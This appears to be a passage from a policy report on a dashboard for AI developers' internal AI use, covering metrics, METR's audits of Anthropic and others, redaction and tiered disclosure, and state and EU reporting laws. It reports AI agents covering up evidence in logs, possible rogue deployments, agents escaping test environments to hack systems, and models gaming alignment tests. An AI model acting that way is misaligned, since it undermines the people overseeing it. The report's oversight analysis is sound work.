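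Agent counts are probably the easiest to check, because agents can't work without sending requests to a model. An evaluator could compare the published count with the request logs for a few hours of its choosing. To check incidents, the evaluator would need access to the company's internal records to compare them with what it published. Evaluators should start from the rawest records available. Traffic from Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, was missing from the monitoring logs and appeared only in the original transcripts, so a sample of the logs would have looked normal however large it was.

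Monitoring needs adversarial tests. METR had a staff member spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research later did similar work at OpenAI. These tests are good for finding faults to fix, but they don't produce a number that readers can compare across companies. Testers may differ in skill, and three weeks may be enough time to explore one company's systems but not another's.

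To make detection rates comparable, evaluators would have to stage the same kinds of misbehaviour at every company. Even then, small differences could easily be due to chance, such as when one company's monitors catch 180 of 200 attempts (90%) and another's catch 170 (85%). The evaluators would also have to keep the attempts secret and replace them regularly, or companies could tune their monitors to catch those particular attempts.

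All of these checks depend on accurate logs, but in some cases agents could alter the logs of their own activity. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect the tools that record agents' activity as critical security infrastructure. An evaluator checking a dashboard should find out which agents can write to the logs behind it.

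### What outside access has shown

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the closest thing so far to a cross-company check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole.

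METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them very hard to shut down. The exercise is also relevant to a dashboard because it showed that four rival companies could answer the same outside group's questions about the same four weeks, including questions about unreleased models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

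However, METR acknowledged making concessions to get the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have left without public notice before approving disclosures, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It had a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety in the public report, whereas a dashboard would exist to make those comparisons.

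METR's later reviews of Anthropic's August risk report were more pointed. In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment and agreed that the risk was probably low. But it had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they led it to suspect that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence indicated.

That finding suggests a low-effort addition to any dashboard. When a company withholds details behind a figure, an evaluator who has seen them could state whether the published figure is too favourable, too unfavourable or about right in light of them. Readers would then know in which direction to adjust the figure without the company having to publish the details.

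In its November review of the section on automated research, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of two years' progress in one. Anthropic had said in August that it had not. METR's separate estimate of Anthropic's acceleration helps explain why it chose the word "plausible", because the central figure is almost exactly at the threshold and the range extends well to either side.

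The answer also depends on whether the definition counts only the speed-up from AI or the speed-up from all causes. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of the threshold, while all causes together would reach it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised an analysis of where the company stood against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat. With estimates this close to the threshold, a figure published without an error range would have suggested more certainty than anyone had.

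### Evaluators who stay

METR's work on acceleration lasted about 11 weeks, whereas the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit would stay. Anthropic wants to give them about the same access to its processes, systems and data as its own risk assessment teams have, so that they can verify safety practices as well as monitor the published figures.

The first of them had begun work by November, but no dashboard figure they have checked appears to be public yet. McCandlish said that METR's assessment was separate and had started well before the plan.

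Evaluators working permanently inside a company could count agents on a day chosen without warning, follow the same measurement from one quarter to the next, and notice when staff moved work to a system outside the count. If the evaluators came from more than one organisation, two groups could grade the same sample separately, and their disagreement would give a rough estimate of the error range. But people who share an office with the staff they are checking may come to see things as those staff do, which is a familiar worry with bank supervisors. The evaluators would need the right to publish disagreements with the company as well as the right to inspect its work.

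An evaluator's independence depends on access as well as money. METR takes donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to an Associated Press story on NewsBreak. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This funding makes it much less dependent on AI companies than a financial auditor is on its paying clients. The companies give METR access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. More importantly, METR can do little of this work if a company withdraws access. A reader commenting on the Frontier Risk Report thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies did.

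The terms of access have varied between projects. For the Frontier Risk Report, companies approved the release of their own non-public information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. A dashboard would need common terms for access and redaction nearly as much as common definitions. If each company negotiated its own terms, a gap in one row could mean either that the company had something secret to withhold or that it had negotiated more freedom to withhold information.

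### Gaming and selective reporting

A company can improve its figures by changing what it counts, what it does or what it publishes. Whether it wants a figure to be high or low may also change. A high automation share is now good publicity for a company that sells AI to other businesses, but if a law limited the speed of automated research, the same company would want a low share.

A company could report a lower level of automation without slowing down. Suppose its agents carry out tasks from a general request, and the company then requires an engineer to click "approve" before each step. The reported level would drop from AL4, where AI leads, to AL3, where a person directs it closely, but nothing important would have changed if nobody reads the steps.

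If a company reports a lower automation share because it has added human approvals, the dashboard should also show staff spending more hours instructing agents and reviewing their work, since closer direction takes time. If the hours stay the same, the new approvals are probably a formality. This is one more reason to read metrics together, as Chan and colleagues advise. A company could falsify both figures, but it would have to keep them consistent with each other and with records that evaluators could inspect.

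Some changes in the figures will be real. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if companies agree to pace development, because such an agreement would be meant partly to move resources from capabilities to safety. If safety's share of compute rose, an evaluator would have to find out how much of the rise came from new safety projects and how much from relabeling existing work as safety. The evaluator could start by comparing the largest jobs before and after the agreement.

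Training can also spoil a measurement unintentionally. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether models score well on alignment tests because they behave better or because training taught them to do well on those tests. Publishing the scores every quarter would increase the pressure to raise them.

Selective reporting is harder to catch because every figure a company publishes may be accurate. In an unusual check on its August risk report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it assess the report's honesty. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, the model judged the report mostly candid but found one section more reassuring than the full record justified. It also objected that the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

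Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but readers still didn't learn what the incident was. A company's own model is a weak substitute for an outside reviewer, since the company trained it and chose what information it received. A fixed list of entries would help, because a company could not quietly drop a measurement after a bad quarter. Incidents don't fit a fixed list, but an evaluator with access to the full record could confirm that the published accounts include the most serious ones, or at least state how many they omit.

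### Whether evidence should come before audits

Much of the discussion in September was about outside groups verifying companies' pacing commitments or auditing their safety policies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, thought the science was not ready for this. An auditor needs a clear claim and an agreed standard to judge it by. Cotra thinks AI safety has neither, because companies' claims about the risk are too general to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control.

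Cotra would therefore put more effort into producing evidence. Outside investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for ways to test them and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

Cotra gives three reasons for making the evidence public. First, companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from publications, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Current documents often lack the detail another company would need to copy a method and test it. Second, outside scientists could help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain than company employees from going faster. Third, other researchers could judge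 the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

METR's experience offers a good deal of support for this. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that one risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the company's report. An auditor's one-word verdict would have hidden that difference. Cotra's argument is strongest against audits that certify a company as safe, because readers would take the certificate as evidence of something nobody yet knows how to measure.

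This objection is weaker against audits of simple facts. An evaluator can establish that 30,000 agents were running, or that a company's monitors never received a tenth of the traffic, without a theory of how AI might escape control. Toner and colleagues accept that indicators of research automation are hard to interpret, but think that collecting the existing ones more systematically could give a significantly clearer picture. Checking figures also shows where the definitions are vague. For example, having two experts grade the same hundred tasks would show how often they disagree about AL3 and AL4.

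Public evidence is also limited because, as Cotra acknowledges, companies will redact some of it. Anthropic did this with METR's assessment of its acceleration. When a company won't publish the evidence, an audit by someone who has seen it is the best remaining check.

The two approaches can share most of the work. An evaluator who regrades 200 tasks for an audit could remove confidential details from 20 of them and publish those with both sets of grades and the reasons for each. Outside researchers could then dispute the grading as well as the total. For the first year or so, companies could label the figures provisional and restate them as definitions improved.

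The main reason to begin early is that nobody can measure a past period once its records are gone. If researchers agree in 2028 on a better way to calculate an automation share, they can apply it to 2026 only if companies have kept that year's work records, job logs and transcripts. A requirement to preserve such records could start immediately, before anyone has settled which figures to publish.

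## Protecting proprietary research and security

Old records help the public only if someone outside the company eventually learns what they contain. Companies withhold this information for four main reasons, and who is protected depends on the reason.

| Reason | What a company might withhold | Whose interest it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The mix of data that produced a better model | Mainly the company's |
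| Help to rivals that speeds up a race | Which research ideas saved the most compute | The public's, and also the company's |
| Help to attackers or misbehaving models | A way to switch off a monitor | The public's |
| Reputational harm | An embarrassing fault that the company has since fixed | The company's |

In US law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A recipe for training data easily fits that definition. The public benefits a little from this protection, since companies would spend less on research if rivals could copy everything, but disclosure mainly hurts the company. Reputational harm is a weaker reason for secrecy, because customers and voters are better off knowing if bad headlines are the only remaining harm from publishing.

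Security is a much better reason to withhold information. A list of commands that a monitor fails to block would help a hacker, or an AI agent that found it online or in its training data. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR accepted that transparency sometimes trades off against security, so companies need not share everything about their models. It still wanted them to publish their policies for scaling up, disclosing dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks of internal use. Much stronger protection for whistleblowers would help assure the public that companies were following those policies.

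The argument about a race is the hardest to judge because anything that helps rivals catch up also reduces the company's lead, so a company can cite the public interest for a redaction it would want anyway for commercial reasons. One useful test is whether the information shows how the company made progress or only how fast. Most dashboard figures show only how fast. For example, a competitor who learns that Anthropic runs 30,000 agents still doesn't know what they are working on.

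Even a result published without its method can help a rival by showing that something is possible. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning and published little about the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model by January 2025. Knowing that the approach worked probably helped DeepSeek, though its researchers may already have been trying it.

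### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating is the best test so far of how much a company will let outsiders publish. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

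They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on training efficiency, headcounts, records that attributed progress to particular employees, and how much Anthropic spent on running its agents. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration met with them frequently. According to the excerpts thezvi reproduces, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show even to METR in a few cases. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

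Most of METR's team agreed with its estimate of about twice the earlier pace, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4.

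METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, the average respondent felt about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could freely share its broadest conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, the public version lacks key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also couldn't publish a detailed description of the data it had seen, but it listed the important redactions in a table.

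The evidence that persuaded METR is therefore unpublished. Readers can examine some polls and interviews, along with an index whose benchmarks are increasingly too easy for the models. thezvi inferred that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to make. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. A German repost of the report's opening, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's admission that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

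Secrecy was a much smaller problem in METR's earlier report on four companies, which stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The subject may explain the difference, since METR could judge whether agents could escape control mostly by describing their behaviour and the safeguards around them, but would have had to describe the research itself to explain why it is speeding up.

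Anthropic also narrowed the assessment while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached any conclusion. METR might otherwise have provided an outside check on the company's published figure of about 6% for safety.

Bot Mutiny reports two further disclosures by METR about its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

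### The case for the redactions and against them

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions by citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of a race. In a post that ETV Bharat quoted at length, he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said the company was still weighing it.

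The argument is reasonable for some of the missing material. A rival could use estimates of which changes saved the most compute to decide what to try first. If the rival is six months behind Anthropic and the estimates save it two months of experiments, Anthropic's lead falls to four months, and Anthropic has less time to spend on safety before the rival overtakes it.

But the danger of helping rivals doesn't justify keeping the full report from people who will never train a model. thezvi accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but thought Congress should want to read the complete version and should subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested. If Anthropic is mainly worried about a race, it should be fairly willing to show the evidence to a government that can keep it secret.

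The redacted material on bottlenecks is also a greater loss to the public than the details of any one technique. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that finding because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Other experts who saw the same material might have changed METR's understanding again. Anthropic could perhaps have published which kinds of bottleneck it had examined and how close each was, without explaining how its researchers planned to get around them.

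The case for secrecy is weakest for Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

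Disclosing that the estimate was close to two, and might be above it, would not have shown a competitor how to train a model. It would have mattered to readers, because the company's own threshold was roughly two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic could fairly reply that its wording matched its best estimate, but neither trade secrets nor the fear of a race is a good reason to leave out the uncertainty.

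### Which metrics Chan and colleagues would restrict

Chan and colleagues think that commercial sensitivity or individual privacy could justify sharing some of their 14 metrics only with a few outsiders, such as auditors or senior government officials. The table below shows how they suggest sharing seven of the metrics. The last column adds what a reader might learn from the detailed data.

| Metric | Suggested route | What the details could reveal |
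|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Confidential reports to governments | Which large projects the company is considering |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Confidential reports to governments | Weaknesses in safeguards |
| Division of compute | Confidential reports to governments; outside estimates | Research priorities |
| Compute's share of research spending | Confidential reports to governments | Costs and plans to replace staff |
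| Number of researchers | Outside estimates | Which teams are growing |
| How researchers spend their time | Tracking software from outside organisations | The habits of individual employees |
| Staff estimates of AI's benefits | Surveys that outside organisations design | Opinions that staff gave in confidence |

The division of compute has two disclosure routes because outsiders can already estimate part of it. A company gains little by hiding a total that Epoch AI can roughly estimate from spending, but it may have good reason to hide how much compute a particular experiment used.

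The details of a subversion attempt could help another agent, but the number of attempts would not, so a company that withholds the number is mostly protecting its reputation.

### Ranges, indexes and delays

Publishing a range is the simplest way to hide an exact figure. If companies reported their automation share at AL4 only in bands of 25 percentage points, Anthropic's rise to 26% in August would have moved it up one band. The share could then almost double, to 49%, without changing the published band. Narrower bands would show progress sooner but hide less. A company that moves into a new band also reveals its approximate figure, especially if it reports often.

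An index shows change without showing the underlying amounts. METR's estimate is a kind of index, with Anthropic's earlier rate of progress as the base. Readers learn that the rate has roughly doubled but not how much compute or how many researchers that took. Anthropic had already published similar ratios. thezvi notes that about six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speed-up to be at least 1.5 times.

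The choice of base period can make an index misleading, however. METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate would have been 20% higher, the measured acceleration falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6. A dashboard should use a base period of at least a year, publish the reasons for choosing it, and keep it fixed. An index can also reveal a hidden amount if readers combine it with other percentages, as they can with OpenAI's compute figures.

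Delaying publication works well for security weaknesses because companies can fix them in the meantime. METR published its account of the tests of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, 72 days after the tests ended. OpenAI said that by then it had patched the faults affecting its live systems. METR had not verified this, but the findings were probably much less useful to an attacker than they would have been in August.

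Delayed disclosure is a bigger problem for measures of speed. If a company is advancing at twice its old pace, a report that arrives six months late misses as much progress as the company used to make in a year. Brinsa writes that oversight either happens or doesn't in the time between an internal advance and its disclosure. A company could publish its rate of progress promptly and release the methods behind it a year or two later, once competitors had found something similar or better.

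### What industry totals reveal

Governments often publish totals for an industry instead of figures for each company. This protects companies poorly when there are only a few. Suppose two developers report research compute of 40 and 60 units, and a government publishes the total of 100. Each developer can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly.

With four developers, no company acting alone can work out another's figure from the combined total. If their figures are 40, 30, 20 and 10, the largest company learns only that the other three used 60 units between them. But any three that share their figures can calculate the fourth's. An employee who moves between companies could make this easier by bringing a former employer's figure along.

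A total can also reveal the approximate figure of a company that is much larger than the rest. Suppose the figures are 70, 20, 5 and 5. The second-largest company can subtract its own 20 from the total of 100 and learn that the largest used at most 80, only 14% above the true figure. To prevent this, statistical agencies withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within a set percentage. With a limit of 15%, an agency would withhold this total. If the figures were 30, 25, 25 and 20, the same subtraction would give a maximum of 75, far above the true 30, so the agency could publish the total.

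Corrections to published totals can also reveal a single company's data. If a fifth developer joins and the agency restates last quarter's total from 100 to 112 to include it, everyone learns that the newcomer used 12 units. The agency could wait to restate the total until several companies had joined, or start a new series without changing the old one.

Companies may also not trust whoever collects the figures. Cryptography can help them compute a total without revealing their individual figures. In the simplest method, the first company adds a secret random number, say 500, to its figure of 40 and passes 540 to the second. The other three add 30, 20 and 10 in turn, and the last returns 600 to the first, which subtracts 500 and announces the total, 100. No single company has seen another's figure, although the first and third could work out the second's by comparing what they sent and received.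 Stronger methods prevent this, but no method stops companies from subtracting their own figures from a published total to learn the sum of the rest.

Totals also hide differences between companies. If two developers of equal size devote 10% and 2% of their research compute to safety, their combined share is 6%. A reader could not tell from that figure which developer was devoting five times as much as the other, and the company at 2% would have little reason to change. Totals are useful for tracking the industry's pace, but they do little to hold any one developer to account.

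### Who should see what

Tiered disclosure means giving the public, outside evaluators and governments different amounts of detail. METR proposed a version of it in June 2025 in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wanted companies to share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, including those they never release. Information unsuitable for the public could go to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

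METR recognised that information might leak to competitors, and that a company required to report every risk it finds may look less hard for them. Tiered disclosure reduces both problems but does not remove them. A confidential report damages a company's reputation less than a public one, but it can still prompt a regulator to investigate.

In October 2026, METR added proposals for outside assessments, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish the assessments promptly and disclose any redactions or limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR also proposed broad questions about research acceleration that it thought the public needed answers to. Fixed questions suit tiered disclosure because the public can get an answer to each one even when only an evaluator has seen the data behind it.

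Anthropic announced its own tiers the next day. Evaluators at the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact parts of what they publish, but they can challenge the redactions publicly. Those at the third have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's. At the time, METR was at the third tier, with six staff inside the company, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was at the first. Even METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

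CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings under this arrangement and can require only narrowly defined redactions. These terms are better than those of the acceleration assessment, which let the company redact any non-public information. The value of the new terms will depend on how narrow the redactions are in practice, because the facts a company most wants to hide may also be the ones that show how risky a model is.

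The terms came after a dispute about control. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators, weeks after both had publicly endorsed evaluators' independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

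Both companies worried that embedded evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. One remedy under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, which could discourage staff from speaking freely. Another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. That would make a common dashboard harder to check, because no evaluator could grade work from two companies in the same quarter. It might be better to let the same people work at both companies but require them to leave all notes and records from each company on that company's computers.

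### Antitrust

Companies that cooperate also face legal risk under competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

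A dashboard is a smaller step than a joint slowdown, because companies would agree only to report what they were doing. But sharing figures can still reduce competition. For example, companies that had quietly agreed to hold back could use each other's compute figures to check for cheating. Publishing the figures is usually safer than exchanging them privately, since customers and new competitors can use them too.

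US regulators once described a safe way for rivals to exchange data through a third party. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission wrote the terms for health care in the 1990s, and companies in other industries used them as a guide. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if it met these conditions:

- A third party, such as a government agency, university or trade association, managed the survey.
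- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic.
- No provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic by weight.
- Nobody could identify an individual provider's figures from the results.

Frontier developers would have struggled to meet these terms. If five companies accounted for 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of a combined compute total, the largest would exceed the 25% limit. The age of the data would also matter more than it does for nurses' wages. At the rate OpenAI's agent use has been doubling, a three-month-old figure would be only an eighth of the current one.

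The protection no longer exists in any case. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023, calling it too permissive about information sharing, and the Federal Trade Commission did the same that July. Companies lost their assurance that regulators would not challenge such exchanges, though the withdrawal did not make the exchanges illegal. New guidance could restore that assurance for safety figures and specify which ones companies may share. A law requiring each developer to publish the figures would probably be safer still, because companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with one another.

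### Total research transparency

Some researchers think frontier AI research should have almost no secrets. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Plan A*, its recommendation for how the United States should handle the arrival of superintelligence. *Plan A* proposes that the US and China jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners on safety. To make this work, each country would let the other see all of its AI research, and they would discuss and perhaps ban anything that worried them.

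Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes a plan that would let everyone see anything that one AI researcher could see, including training code and model design, and run any experiment that one researcher could run. The plan would keep model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, secret even from the researchers. Customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would also stay private.

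Cotra's argument comes from experience with METR's four-company report. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish mattered to misalignment risk. For example, it could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said they didn't use such designs. But because METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, it had little chance of discovering a danger it hadn't already thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence, and when its members could finally talk to other experts, many new considerations came up.

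Total transparency would let outside scientists follow unexpected leads and discuss them with anyone. It would also make rules easier to enforce. Researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and a strong incentive to find fault, could see when a developer was breaking a rule and complain immediately. A company would find it much harder to give a model a secret loyalty to its owners before selling it to a government.

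The drawbacks would be serious. Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable intellectual property, and that the US would lose much of its lead over China. Companies might also invest less if rivals could copy every improvement immediately. Attackers and misbehaving models could study published safeguards more easily. If the agreement later collapsed, neither country could take back the information it had shared.

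McCandlish's objection to giving rivals a roadmap would be weaker under *Plan A*, because the agreement would limit how they could use it. Without an agreement, full disclosure could speed up the race the plan is supposed to end. Total transparency therefore makes sense only once the limits are in place and each side can verify them, but the dashboard has to work while companies are still competing.

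Cotra expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system in which third parties audit companies, and thinks this could achieve a great deal. But Cotra warns that anything short of total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust AI systems that may soon have tremendous power over them.

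## Legal duties to report, in force and proposed

Several governments require, or will soon require, frontier developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally. California's law took effect in January 2026, the EU has been able to fine companies since August 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a company to publish its automation share, the number of agents it runs or how it divides its compute.

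### State laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

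Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law doesn't specify what the assessment must measure. A company could probably comply by reporting that it had tested its newest internal model for hacking ability and found its safeguards adequate, without mentioning how many agents it ran or who checked their work.

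The public can't read these summaries. Companies submit them to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and SB 53 exempts the summaries from California's public records law. Amendments to the bill removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

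SB 53's ban on misleading statements could also apply to a voluntary dashboard. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company announced that it monitors 100% of its agents' actions, knowing that the figure leaves out agents with access to training code, the attorney general could argue that it had misled people about how it manages risk. An exaggerated figure for the share of code written by AI would probably fall outside the ban, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

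New York's law copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires confidential quarterly summaries, but a company needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule. Current guidance makes each summary due within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

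DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, will administer the law. Large developers must register with it and share its costs. A new centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

DIGIT may be able to create parts of a dashboard without a new statute. The act lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could try to use this power to require a count of agents or the share of training-pipeline changes that experts review. A company might object that such figures go beyond a law about catastrophic risk, and the act's own examples, such as information after an incident, are more modest. From 2028, DIGIT must also send the governor and legislature an annual report that includes anonymised totals for serious incidents. The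 report may include anything else DIGIT considers relevant to safety, so industry totals for other dashboard figures could appear there.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes requirements for a public framework and regular summaries of internal-use risk, as in the other two states. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. An auditor could check whether a company had kept a promise in its framework, such as having an expert review every change to its training pipeline, but a company could avoid that check by promising less.

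### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused.

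A signatory to the Code sends the European AI Office a report on each covered model, which must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. No other rule in force comes as close to requiring companies to disclose what part AI plays in AI research. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what companies should disclose about such use. A company could write only that its model "assists with coding and evaluation", or it could list every task with the hours involved.

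Under the Code, signatories should provide an update at least every six months on their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A company might not have to report on a model that it uses internally but never releases. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that the Act does not state explicitly whether it covers internal use. However, the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself.

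A current dispute may settle how far the Act reaches. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such testing. If they are right, the exemption might also cover agents that write training code for an unreleased model. The Commission would then have little power to ask how the company supervised those agents until it released the model.

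The table compares the regular reports. The state duties fall on large frontier developers, and the EU duties on companies that follow the Code.

| | Report on internal use | Recipient | How often | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summary of risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Framework; a report on each released model | $1 million per violation |
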